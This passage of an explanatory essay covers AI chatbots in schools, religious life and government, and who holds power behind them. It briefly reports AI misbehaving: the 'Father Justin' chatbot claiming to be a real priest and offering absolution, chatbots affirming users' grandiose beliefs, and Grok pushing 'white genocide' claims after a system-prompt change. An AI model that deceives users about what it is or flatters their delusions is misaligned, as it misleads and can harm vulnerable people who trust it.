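Monitoring software makes no decisions itself, but a false alert can lead people with binding authority, such as the police, to act against a child even after a human reviewer has cancelled it. In October 2025, a camera system at a school near Baltimore mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a gun. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't realise this and reported it, and armed police handcuffed the teenager.

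Counselling chatbots both support pupils and monitor them. In early 2025 more than 4,500 pupils in nine American districts could text a "wellbeing companion" called Sonny, according to The Wall Street Journal. The AI suggests replies, and a small team of people monitors the chats and can raise the alarm if a pupil seems to be in danger. Sonny gives some pupils at schools without a counsellor someone to talk to. The monitoring also makes the chats less private than pupils might expect, and Sonny has the school's approval, unlike the companions that teenagers use at home.

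### Homework and lesson plans

Helping students with their work is by far the most common use of chatbots in schools. *More Students Use AI for Homework*, a RAND report by Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), found that the share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent between May and December 2025. The survey covered people aged 12 to 29, so it includes university students. In CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, Schwartz says students used AI to look up answers, get explanations, brainstorm and revise their writing. Looking up an answer and asking for an explanation both count as use, though looking up an answer may replace doing the homework altogether.

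Teachers who use AI mostly use it to prepare lessons. In the OECD's 2024 international survey of teachers, published in 2025, about a third had used AI in their work. Of these, 64 percent had used it to produce lesson plans or activities, but only about a quarter had used it to assess or mark pupils' work. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week. These savings were self-reported, as they were in the British civil service's Copilot trial.

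A teacher who gets a lesson plan from a chatbot has a good chance of noticing if it is bad, because she has to teach it. A quiz is easier to hand out without reading first. Two Romanian pupils told HotNews.ro that their teachers use AI to make quizzes, in one case to save time on marking. If the chatbot gets an answer wrong, a pupil who got it right may lose the mark.

### What the trials found

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known early trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). In autumn 2023 they divided nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had a tutor version, which used hints and solutions from their teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer. The third had only their books and notes.

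Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127 percent better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, but did not think they had learned less. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils who had practised without AI.

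Later trials found gains. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone and colleagues evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, where pupils practised English using Microsoft Copilot with guidance from teachers. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of pupils outside the programme. This is a good result for six weeks, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and the teachers.

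*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class. The 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with each and typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The test came straight after the lesson, so it did not measure what they remembered at the end of the year. Harvard students may also be better than most 13-year-olds at working alone.

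*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a third trial, in which Google and the British company Eedi used a model to draft messages to 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors read each message before it was sent and approved about 76 percent with little or no change. Afterwards, pupils who had this help solved 66.2 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and one of the companies had built the model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim in Savage Minds, an online magazine, that research consistently finds human tutors far more effective.

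All these trials used models that developers have since replaced. Newer ones make fewer mistakes in mathematics, but this does not solve the problem that Bastani and colleagues found, which is that students copy the chatbot's answers. Copying is even more tempting when the chatbot is always right.

### The school with no teachers

In an October 2026 article in The New American, *Chicago Opens First “Teacher-Free” AI School as Global Push Accelerates*, Newman presented a new Chicago school as part of a global push to replace teachers with AI. Alpha, a network of private, for-profit schools, opened the school on 8 September for children from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Alpha Chicago opens as city's first AI, teacher-free school* (2026). CBS News reports in *New private school in downtown Chicago using artificial intelligence to teach students* that about 50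 pupils have enrolled, at nearly $55,000 a year each.

Alpha has many adults on site, whom it calls "guides". They look after pupils' motivation and emotions while the children study core subjects on their laptops for about two hours each morning. Pupils spend the rest of the day on skills such as cooking, public speaking and using public transport. The lead guide, Carrington Haas, told CBS News for *This teacherless school says AI can teach students* that guides do not teach academic subjects, though Haas, who used to work in traditional schools, rejects the word "teacherless". A remote team that includes licensed teachers builds the curriculum, checks each child's data every day and holds coaching calls with pupils who remain stuck.

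Alpha also denies that its pupils use chatbots. Its software gives them problems, returns to earlier material if they keep making the same mistake, and does not let them move on until they have mastered a lesson. Brian Howell, the school's dean of parents, said that AI does not make "any decisions about what students learn". This is hard to reconcile with software that chooses a child's next exercise, unless he means that people wrote the curriculum and can override the program. Charles Tocci, an education professor at Loyola University Chicago, said he could not tell how much of the software is AI from what Alpha publishes.

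Alpha says its pupils score in the top 1 percent on national tests. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, who has visited Alpha's campuses, told CBS News that no outside evidence clearly supports its claims. Families who can pay $55,000 and choose an experimental school are unlikely to be typical, even if Alpha does not select pupils by grades. Carol Burris, who runs an advocacy group for public schools, said that a free charter school in Arizona that uses the same model did "dismally" compared with the state's public schools.

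The program probably shapes an Alpha pupil's morning more than a chatbot shapes most children's homework. But her parents chose it, can call the people who run it and can withdraw her. A child would be in a much weaker position if her only local school adopted the same software and kept no teacher who could overrule it.

### Will they still question authority?

Savage Minds argues that chatbots in schools harm democracy, which needs citizens who can think for themselves. Public schools exist largely to produce such citizens, but chatbots encourage pupils to take shortcuts instead. A pupil who has never had to build an argument may be unable to tell when a minister's argument is bad. On this view, schools could prepare people for algocracy even if they never let an algorithm make a decision.

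Many pupils share the worry. In the RAND survey, 67 percent thought that AI harms students' critical thinking, up from 54 percent earlier in 2025. This view was more common among students who did not use AI (78 percent) than among those who did (60 percent). As Schwartz told Education Week (2026), "Just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof". Students who see no harm may also be wrong, since Bastani's pupils learned less without noticing.

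Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reports that 38 percent of teenagers who use AI say it leads them to come up with fewer ideas of their own, while 66 percent say it helps them understand their schoolwork. The same student could experience both effects if she used a chatbot to understand photosynthesis and also to avoid thinking about *Macbeth*.

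Savage Minds also recounts how the average mark in a course at Brown University fell from 96 percent on a take-home exam to 48 percent on an in-person exam, which the instructor held after suspecting that students had used AI. This suggests that many students could not do the work they had handed in. The drop is weaker evidence that AI had made them less able, because students have always done worse without notes or as much time, and some may never have learned the material.

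Defenders of AI tutoring reply that a well-designed tutor makes pupils think harder. It can withhold the answer, ask a pupil to justify each step and present an argument for her to attack. A teacher with 30 pupils can rarely do this for each of them. Even without computers, schools have often encouraged deference by rewarding children who repeat what the textbook says.

The trials support this reply only for mathematics, English and physics. They did not test whether pupils became more willing to challenge someone in authority, and pupils can do well in these subjects without becoming more willing to do so. Researchers could test this by having a trusted source make a false claim to pupils who had spent a year with or without the tutor, then comparing how many in each group object. Until someone does, the political half of the critics' argument remains a plausible guess.

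Anecdotal evidence is mixed. A Romanian mother told HotNews.ro that her children no longer trust themselves to say anything that AI hasn't edited. In the same article, a five-year-old looks at a story's pictures and tells the student teacher that AI made them.

### Promotion and resistance

The American government wants more AI in schools. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a White House task force and required agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies to create teaching materials on AI literacy and critical thinking. It required the education secretary to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI-based materials, tutoring and careers advice. Under the order, teacher-training grants should also favour AI, including for "improving teacher training and evaluation".

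A district short of money has a good reason to choose whatever the grants favour, although the order does not require any school to buy a chatbot or give software power over pupils. The mention of evaluation could eventually matter more to teachers than to children, since a school that relied on AI to assess its staff would be using it to help make decisions about their jobs.

Some universities have made agreements directly with AI companies. In early 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Savage Minds lists similar partnerships between Anthropic and Dartmouth and between Google and Barnard College, and blames administrators who think like corporate managers. It also reports that California's community colleges asked the state in November 2026 for $21 million to build their own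 AI network, as a cheaper alternative to commercial suppliers. Students can ignore a free ChatGPT account unless a lecturer requires them to use it for an assignment.

Opposition is growing among academics and students, according to a New York Times report by Dana Goldstein that Savage Minds cites. Some lecturers have moved exams back into the classroom. Teachers' unions are divided because the American Federation of Teachers has accepted money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The union can argue that teachers who understand the tools are better able to refuse the bad ones, while critics think it is helping the companies find customers.

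New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later. By March 2026 the city was debating a moratorium on AI in schools, according to *Students Say AI Hurts Their Critical Thinking* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish. Los Angeles withdrew a chatbot called Ed in 2024, months after launching it, because the company that built it had collapsed financially. Prosecutors later charged the company's founder with fraud.

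School rules on AI are often unclear. In a survey described by the newsletter psychoftech, about half of teenagers said their school had rules on when they could use AI, and more than half said the rules varied by teacher. Among parents, 55 percent were unsure what the rules were. Two-thirds of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork regardless of the policy. Schools can block chatbots on their own computers, but pupils can usually still use them on their phones.

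## Chatbots in religious life

Religious authority generally binds only the people who accept it. Unlike a child who has to go to school, an adult in most countries can legally stop going to church. For believers, though, religious authority can extend further than the state's, to what they eat, whom they marry and what they expect after death. A chatbot with religious authority would therefore have no power over most of the public, but it might have a lot over its followers.

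### What makes someone a religious authority

Religious authority usually combines knowledge of texts, an office that others confer, and personal guidance. Suppose a Muslim woman missed nine days of fasting during Ramadan because she was ill, and wants to know whether she has to make them up. She has three reasons to ask her imam. He has studied the Quran and its interpreters, her mosque recognises him as its imam, and he knows her and saw how ill she was.

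Religions differ in how much a cleric's authority depends on learning and how much on ordination. A Catholic professor may know far more theology than her parish priest, but only the priest can absolve sins, because a bishop ordained him. A rabbi's standing depends much more on learning. Sunni Islam has no sacramental priesthood, so recognition by scholars, a congregation or the state serves some of the same purposes as ordination. Many Protestants hold that believers can read scripture for themselves, so their pastors have less authority that a machine could take over.

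Knowledge is the easiest of the three for a chatbot to acquire. It can find and compare passages faster than any imam, but it may also invent them. At best this makes it an authority in the way a historian is. Knowing more can't give it a religious office, because a religious body has to confer one, and some have rules that would exclude a chatbot. Catholic canon law, for example, allows only baptised men to become priests.

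Religious guidance is harder to classify. A chatbot with a memory can take a woman's illness into account and answer her at three in the morning, when her imam is asleep. But its only information about her is what she types, while the imam might notice that she looks too thin to fast. He also has to face her if his advice turns out badly. A company may also store what its users confess to a chatbot, whereas a Catholic priest who deliberately reveals what someone confessed is excommunicated.

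Islamic law distinguishes advice from binding authority. A mufti's fatwa is a scholarly opinion, and the person who asked for it can seek another, while a judge's ruling binds the parties. A chatbot that answers religious questions seems to be at most an adviser. However, the woman is asking what God requires of her, and once she trusts the answer, she can't ignore it as she might ignore a navigation app. The third step of the argument about chatbots, from deference to authority, is therefore more plausible here than in most of private life. But this authority depends on her trust, which she can withdraw without anyone's permission.

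Leaving a religion can still be hard, since a woman who rejects her community's teaching may lose her family. Some governments also enforce religious decisions. Israel's rabbinical courts control divorce between Jews, and a fatwa in Malaysia can become legally binding on a state's Muslims once the authorities publish it in the official gazette. If a religious court signed rulings that a chatbot had drafted, without judging the cases itself, it would be delegating its decisions to the chatbot. Most religious chatbots so far have a much more limited role.

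### A digital imam with fixed answers

Muslim authorities in Kazakhstan have described their planned app, Imam AI, in more detail than those in Bashkortostan have described their digital imam. The Spiritual Administration of Muslims of Kazakhstan, which runs the project, intends the app not to issue its own rulings or interpretations. According to Kazinform's *Imam AI запускают в Казахстане*, it will draw only on official fatwas and on questions and answers that the Administration has approved. Users will receive prewritten, checked answers on matters such as prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. If the database has no answer, the app will pass the question to a human specialist.

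The board's staff built the app without outside IT companies, and the board accepts full responsibility for the content. It hopes the app will counter general-purpose chatbots, whose answers users often mistake for official ones. Supreme Mufti Nauryzbay Taganuly also wants the app to give quicker answers and reduce the clergy's workload, according to Qazinform's *Imam AI*.

Under this design, the board still decides the answers, and the software only finds the relevant one. The software can still match a question to the wrong answer. Many scholars hold that someone who recovers from an illness should make up her missed fasts, but that someone with a permanent illness should feed the poor instead. If the woman doesn't mention that her illness is permanent, she may get an orthodox ruling that doesn't apply to her.

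The board also decides which interpretation of Islam the app teaches. Taganuly told the news site BAQ.KZ in October 2026 that the app would be a "Kazakh imam", giving the example of horse meat, which Kazakhs eat and Muslims in some other countries do not. An answer that suits Muslims in Cairo may not suit those in Astana, but a single approved database leaves out Kazakh imams who would answer differently. The board had planned a pilot for May 2026, and Taganuly said in October that the app still needed work.

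### Father Justin loses his collar

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched "Father Justin", a chatbot that appeared as an animated, bearded priest in clerical dress. Users soon reported that the character claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi, heard a confession and offered absolution. It also told one user that it would be acceptable to baptise a baby in Gatorade, a sports drink.

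Catholic teaching requires a priest for absolution and water for baptism, so the absolution given by the chatbot Father Justin had no effect, and a baptism that followed its advice would have been invalid. A user who believed that a priest had absolved her might not go to a real one. Within days Catholic Answers replaced the priest character with a layman called Justin, in ordinary clothes. The change did not make the model more accurate, but it removed one reason for users to follow its wrong answers.

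Longbeard, a technology company, presents Magisterium AI as a research tool. The name comes from the term for the Catholic Church's teaching authority, but the Vatican doesn't own it. It searches a large library of Church documents and cites the ones it uses, so a priest preparing a class can check its answers. He still needs some training to judge whether it chose the right documents and gave a medieval text and a recent papal letter their proper weight, because the citations don't show this.

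### Jesus by subscription

Many popular religious apps are not backed by a church. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Bible Chat, a Christian app, had more than 30 million downloads. Hallow, a Catholic prayer app that also offers a chatbot, had briefly ranked first in Apple's app store. Downloads are a poor measure of religious influence because they include people who opened the app once and many who came for recorded prayers.

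Text With Jesus, from the California company Catloaf Software, lets people message characters including Jesus and Mary, and paying users can also talk to Satan. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, examined five Jesus chatbots in 2025 and found that no church had produced or endorsed them. Most came from companies hoping to profit from them.

A chatbot that speaks as Jesus is presented as having more authority than Father Justin had, because a Christian can believe a priest is wrong about Jesus but has nobody above Jesus to appeal to. The companies tell users that they are talking to software, and many users probably treat the conversation as a game or a way to explore the Bible. But for those who take the voice seriously, the company that writes the chatbot's instructions decides what "Jesus" says about subjects such as divorce.

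Hindu scripture bots raise a similar difficulty. Several developers have built versions of GitaGPT, which uses the Bhagavad Gita to answer questions, often in the voice of the god Krishna. The BBC reported in 2025 that a version by Vikas Sahu, a business student in Rajasthan, gained 100,000 users within days. In the Gita, Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives, and commentators have argued for centuries about how this applies to other people. When the news site Rest of World tested several of these bots in 2023, some answered that killing was acceptable if it was a person's duty. Those models are old, but applying a line about one battle to a user's life still requires an interpretation that the scripture alone doesn't provide.

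Muslim developers have tried to limit their bots to scholars' work. *About the Project* on umma.ru describes an assistant from the Russian publisher UMMA GROUP that draws on the site's own materials, including books and lectures by Shamil Alyautdinov. New users get their first question free and a supply of "UmmaCoins". The company can therefore earn money from religious questions while spreading one author's approach to Islam.

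The makers of another app, IslamChat, write on Google's website for developers that it uses Google's Gemini model with a collection of 145,000 questions that trusted scholars have answered. Gemini first translates the user's question into Arabic, so that the search also finds Arabic material. It condenses the conversation into a single question that makes sense on its own, then adapts the retrieved answers to the user. The app answers only questions that the collection covers, and it links every answer to its source.

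In the last step, a model rewrites a scholar's answer. This makes IslamChat more flexible than Kazakhstan's planned app but also riskier, because the model can drop a qualification. The developers say that whoever builds such an adviser is spiritually responsible if it misleads people. Believers may find this more reassuring than a company's terms of service, but it gives them no practical way to complain.

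### Services led by AI

In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, that ChatGPT had largely written. Jonas Simmerlein, a theologian at the University of Vienna, organised it for a national church gathering. Four avatars on a screen took turns leading the 40-minute service. The Associated Press reported that some people were impressed that the service worked at all. Others disliked the flat voices, and one woman said the service had no heart and no soul.

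A Lutheran church in Helsinki held a similar service in March 2025. Its priest, Petja Kopperoinen, used AI tools to write the sermons and some of the songs, compose the music and create the images. The service featured an avatar of the late Finnish president Urho Kekkonen, and more than 120 people attended.

The term "AI-led" overstates the AI's role in both events, since clergy or theologians planned them, chose the prompts and could have switched off the screen. The congregations came partly out of curiosity, and there is no sign that either church meant to replace its pastor.

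For about two months in 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, let visitors sit in its confessional and talk to an AI Jesus on a screen. The chapel made clear that this was not confession. About 1,000 people took part, and of the more than 230 who gave feedback, two-thirds described a spiritual experience. Those who tried it and gave feedback were probably unusually open to the idea, but their responses suggest that some believers can find religious value in a machine.

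### Robot preachers and human credibility

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) that believers tend to trust human preachers more. Their first study compared people who heard a sermon from a human priest with people who heard one from Mindar, a robot preacher at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. The second randomly assigned 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear a human or a robot. Those who heard a robot found it less credible and showed less religious commitment afterwards, for example by donating less money.

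In a third study, which used no robot, 274 American Christians read a sermon attributed to either a human or an AI. They found it less credible when they thought an AI had written it, partly because they doubted that an AI could think and feel.

The researchers base their explanation on the idea that people judge religious leaders by what they sacrifice. A monk who gives up money and marriage offers some evidence that he believes what he preaches, but a robot can't offer this evidence because it has nothing to give up. This may explain why AI does worse at preaching than in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it out-argued champion debaters. A policy debate depends heavily on information, whereas preachers ask people to live differently, and listeners want to know whether the preachers live that way themselves.

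These are early results, and a clumsy robot in a temple is very different from a current chatbot on a phone. The third study is the most relevant today because it isolated the effect of believing that an AI was the author. In practice, people often don't realize that an AI is the author. Around the end of 2022, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi in the Hamptons, read his congregation a sermon that ChatGPT had written and asked who the author was. People suggested well-known rabbis. When he told them it was ChatGPT, they applauded, and he replied that he was "deathly afraid".

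A preacher who uses a chatbot without saying so lends its words his own credibility. A 2025 survey of church leaders by the American groups AI for Church Leaders and Exponential found that 61 percent used AI at least weekly, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Leaders who already use AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. In 2024 the Christian polling firm Barna found that only 12 percent of American pastors were comfortable using AI to write sermons, while 43 percent saw merit in using it to research and prepare them.

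A pastor who is short of time the night before a service can easily go from researching a sermon with a chatbot to having the chatbot write it. If he asks for three illustrations and uses the first, the chatbot has influenced the sermon, but he has still chosen what to say. If he reads out a chatbot's text that he has barely looked at, he is deferring to the chatbot, and his congregation is deferring to him. They may never learn that a chatbot wrote the sermon, though they remain free to disagree with it.

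Surveys give very different impressions depending on the question. In a 2025 Barna survey, about three in ten American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's. The same year, 73 percent told Pew Research Center that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could consistently give both answers. Barna also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to overstate agreement.

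### Whose religion do chatbots favour?

A chatbot can treat faiths unequally even when it isn't presented as a religious figure. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou gave GPT-3 an unfinished sentence about two Muslims walking into a place. GPT-3 added violence in 66 of 100 completions, far more often than for other religious groups. When they first described Muslims with positive adjectives, the rate fell to about 20 percent. GPT-3 is now very old and lacked the training that made later chatbots more careful, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

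A more recent complaint is that chatbots are too secular. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) tested 28 models on seven areas of life, including relationships, character, and faith and spirituality. The best model scored 72 out of 100 overall, and faith was among the models' weakest areas.

How much the test results matter depends on who decided what counts as a good answer. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, backed the test, and someone who thinks people can flourish without religion would score the same answers differently. Some questions also have no neutral answer. If a grieving man asks where his wife is now, a chatbot can tell him what several religions teach, which he may find cold, or answer from one of them. A parish priest can answer from his own religion because the man knows which one the priest represents.

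### Users who find a god in the machine

In 2025 Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them or had chosen them for a sacred mission. In some cases the users treated the chatbot itself as a divine being. A chatbot's tendency to affirm what users think could encourage such beliefs, although some of these people may already have been becoming ill. Because these are individual cases from an unknown number of users, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

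Deliberate worship of AI has had little success. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for a godlike AI, but it has had far less influence than an ordinary prayer app. He closed it within a few years and announced its revival in 2023.

### What religious bodies say

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, starts from the idea that human intelligence is part of being made in God's image. It denies that AI can replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships (LaPresse, 2025), and it warns against treating AI as a person or a god. Its argument about idolatry draws on the Psalms, which mock idols that have mouths but cannot speak. AI may be more seductive than those idols because it at least seems to speak, but the note concludes that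 people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, because people made it.

This objection applies more strongly to a Jesus chatbot than to Magisterium AI. The note describes AI as a product of human intelligence that can assist people, and a search tool for Church documents fits that description well.

Pope Leo XIV has addressed AI in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative letters a pope writes. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its theme as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the industrial age. He had already compared AI with the industrial revolution when he took his name in 2025. The Vatican therefore places AI within its teaching on labour and human dignity, which concerns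 far more people than the users of prayer apps.

In an interview published in 2025, Leo said he had refused to authorize an AI version of himself that would grant anyone a personal audience. In February 2026 he told priests in Rome not to write their homilies with AI, because a homily should share the preacher's own faith. Jackson and colleagues found that listeners want something similar.

No single authority sets Protestant teaching on AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 urging members to help shape AI without fearing it or embracing it uncritically. An evangelical statement of principles from 2019 rejected assigning moral agency to any technology. That principle would rule out a machine as pastor but allow Bible study software.

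In Judaism, whether a chatbot can perform a religious role often depends on obligation. Under a principle in the Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, a person who is not obliged to perform a commandment cannot fulfil it for others. A machine has no commandments to keep, so it seems unable to lead prayers on a congregation's behalf. This reasoning does not prevent a chatbot from explaining the Talmud to a student. Rabbi Daniel Nevins examined such questions in a 2019 legal opinion for the Conservative movement's law committee, along with people's responsibility for what autonomous machines do for them.

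Muslim leaders likewise accept some uses and reject others. Mufti Albir Krganov, who heads a national Muslim organisation in Russia, warned against robots with the faces and voices of dead parents, according to RIA Novosti. Farkhat Khusnutdinov, the rector of the Bolgar Islamic Academy in Tatarstan, said AI could be an effective tool for teaching and research but could not replace living contact between mentor and pupil. Tatar-inform reported that he spoke at a meeting where a representative of Al-Azhar University in Cairo explained how to bring AI into Islamic studies while keeping them authentic.

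In *Between the Visible Text and the Hidden Intention*, a research project on AI fatwas in Arab society in Israel, Alinat-Abed argues that an automatic adviser may replace a scholar who acts as a moral and communal figure, so something could be lost even when the ruling is accurate. The woman who missed her fasts may get the right answer from an app but lose contact with an imam who would have asked how she was.

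Some clergy welcome the apps as a way to reach people who would never have asked an imam or a rabbi anything. The British rabbi Jonathan Romain told The New York Times that a whole generation has never been inside a church or synagogue, and that spiritual apps are their way into faith. For these users, the chatbot does not replace a member of the clergy, but it may be where they first learn what their religion teaches.

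In October 2026, representatives of several religions met in Astana to discuss a code of ethics for AI in religious life. Religious bodies could use such a code to govern tools like Imam AI, but they could not enforce it against a company that sells conversations with a Jesus chatbot.

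## Who holds the power behind a chatbot

Kazakhstan's religious authorities are writing the answers for Imam AI, and a company in California writes the instructions for its Jesus chatbot. People who take advice from either one are following other people, whom they never meet. This suggests that the term "algocracy" is misleading, because if companies and officials choose what the systems do, they hold the power and the algorithms are their tools.

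The objection is convincing against the dramatic sense of "algocracy", in which computers themselves have the final say. It is less convincing against the sense that Aneesh and Danaher use, because software can limit what people decide no matter who set it up. The word need not mean that algorithms rule, just as "bureaucracy", which comes from the French word for a desk, does not mean that desks rule. Danaher would use the term "epistocracy" for a system in which a few programmers steer everyone else.

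But the objection still matters to the argument about chatbots, because if deference gives a chatbot effective authority, anyone who wants to challenge that authority needs to know who holds it.

### Where people's choices enter

Suppose the benefits office buys a chatbot for its website, and the woman with the bad back asks it whether she should claim. The answer depends on choices that several groups of people made, mostly long before she asked.

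The developer chose the text the model learned from. If much of it came from forums where people complain about failed claims, the model may describe the process as hopeless, although nobody meant to discourage her. The developer also wrote principles for the model's conduct and trained the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. A principle of caution about legal questions could lead the chatbot to send her to a lawyer she can't afford.

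Before a user's question reaches the model, the software adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, which can be written by the developer or the office using the chatbot. Changing these instructions is much easier than retraining the model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published its prompts.

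If the chatbot searches for information, somebody decides where it looks. The office could restrict it to official guidance, which would probably make the answers more accurate but leave out advice from charities that help people appeal. The office's contract with the developer also determines whether the developer can replace the model without notice and whether an outside auditor can test it. If the office checked the answers in March and the developer changed the model in June, the check may no longer be a good guide to the chatbot's answers.

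Some evidence suggests that developers' choices affect what people think. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which models reflected their creators' ideological commitments, and an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's stated views towards the model's. They also point out that newspapers can expose a rival's slant because its articles are public, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. The woman therefore has no easy way to learn that the chatbot also discouraged her neighbour.

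### Governing with AI

Schneier and Sanders accept most of the objection. They write that people are "already being governed with AI" but do not expect AI to govern fully any time soon. One of their examples is Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. In December 2025 the agency that runs it introduced a programme that rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. Officials could just as well have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Because they chose the aim, a patient who is wrongly refused treatment has good reason to blame them as well as the software.

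Because AI increases the power of whoever uses it, Schneier and Sanders want governments to use it in ways that spread power out. They are open to judges choosing their own models to help interpret statutes, as the American federal judge Kevin Newsom did in 2024. But they worry about one company's product becoming standard throughout the courts, because an appeal court using the same model as the trial court might repeat its mistake. Legislators may depend less on lobbyists if they use AI to draft their own bills, but a legislator who uses it to write up her party leaders' wishes gives them her power.

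On this view, responsibility lies with the people who adopt a tool and decide its purpose. The view is harder to apply when people don't know they are using the tool. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT, and its sponsor revealed this only afterwards. The other councillors were still responsible for their votes, much as they would have been if a lobbyist had secretly written the text.

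### Lepore's artificial state

Lepore is more worried about where this is going. According to Blizovsky, her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) contrasts liberal democracy, where authority comes from citizens, with a system in which machines and algorithms influence the decisions that shape people's lives. Lepore too sees people behind the machines, and in a 2024 New Yorker essay she described the artificial state as a communications infrastructure that political strategists and companies use to organise and automate political debate.

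Blizovsky compares the political visions of some Silicon Valley thinkers with the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to run North America in place of elected politicians. She adds that building advanced AI does not show that someone wants to abolish democracy. The problem is treating technical success as a reason to give the technology's owners political authority, which is Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" with engineers as the experts.

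The comparison has limits, because the technocrats openly asked to govern, while AI companies gain influence mostly by selling things people want. But it implies that the companies' owners are responsible for more than product defects, and that politicians who hand over public functions without a public debate bear some responsibility too.

### Hidden hierarchies

Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) argues that algorithms make it harder for people to see what owners are doing, and therefore to hold them responsible. The title adapts "high modernism", the political scientist James Scott's term for states imposing simple categories on people in order to control them. Surnames, for example, made it possible to tax individuals. In high-tech modernism, machine learning classifies people as a bureaucracy does and, like a market, constantly adjusts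 to how they respond.

Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely used crude categories such as race, sex and neighbourhood. Anyone who looked at a map could see "redlining", the practice of marking mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. Lenders then turned to individual credit scores, and some later systems used signals as weak as the average battery level of a person's phone. Residents of a redlined street could campaign together, but two neighbours with low scores may never learn that they were refused for the same reason, so they have little to organise around.

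Companies still decide what such an algorithm should maximise, for example the time people spend on an app. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that hierarchy has survived but become less visible. If they are right, a regulator who wants to hold a company responsible needs to know what goals the company set, since individual results will rarely reveal them.

*AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds on Farrell's work with other researchers. It compares language models with markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents, which makes it even harder to identify who rules. A price compresses a lot of information about supply and demand into one number, and an official form reduces a household to a few boxes. A language model compresses an enormous body of text, so its users are dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

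Developers train a model to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar. A claimant with an ordinary back injury might get a good answer while one with a rare disease gets a bad one, although nobody decided to treat her worse. Perhaps nobody holds the power in that case, just as nobody in particular sets the price of bread. Governments still regulate markets, for example by breaking up monopolies, and they could require an office to test its chatbot on rare cases before using it.

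### Buying a model and its values

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a more direct transfer of power, in which governments that buy AI models also acquire the values the developers built into them. They call this "normative centralization." Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so most governments have to buy or borrow them. The developer has already decided which requests the model should refuse and which views it should treat as reasonable, so a government that adopts the model also adopts these decisions, although its parliament never debated them.

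They compare this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but influence through a model's values is harder to notice. Suppose a ministry asks a foreign model to summarise the options for reforming inheritance law, and the model, working as its developer intended, leaves out those the developer considers discriminatory. Ministers may never see the option that most of their voters prefer.

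Governments can avoid this by adding their own instructions or training the model further on their own examples, so the developer's defaults matter most where officials lack the skill or the mandate to change them. Governments can also use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt. One capable country could adapt a model for others that share its language. Officials would still need chips from a few suppliers, and someone would still have to choose the model's values. Researchers have tried letting representative groups of citizens draft a model's principles. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures as those with developers' principles, and showed less bias.

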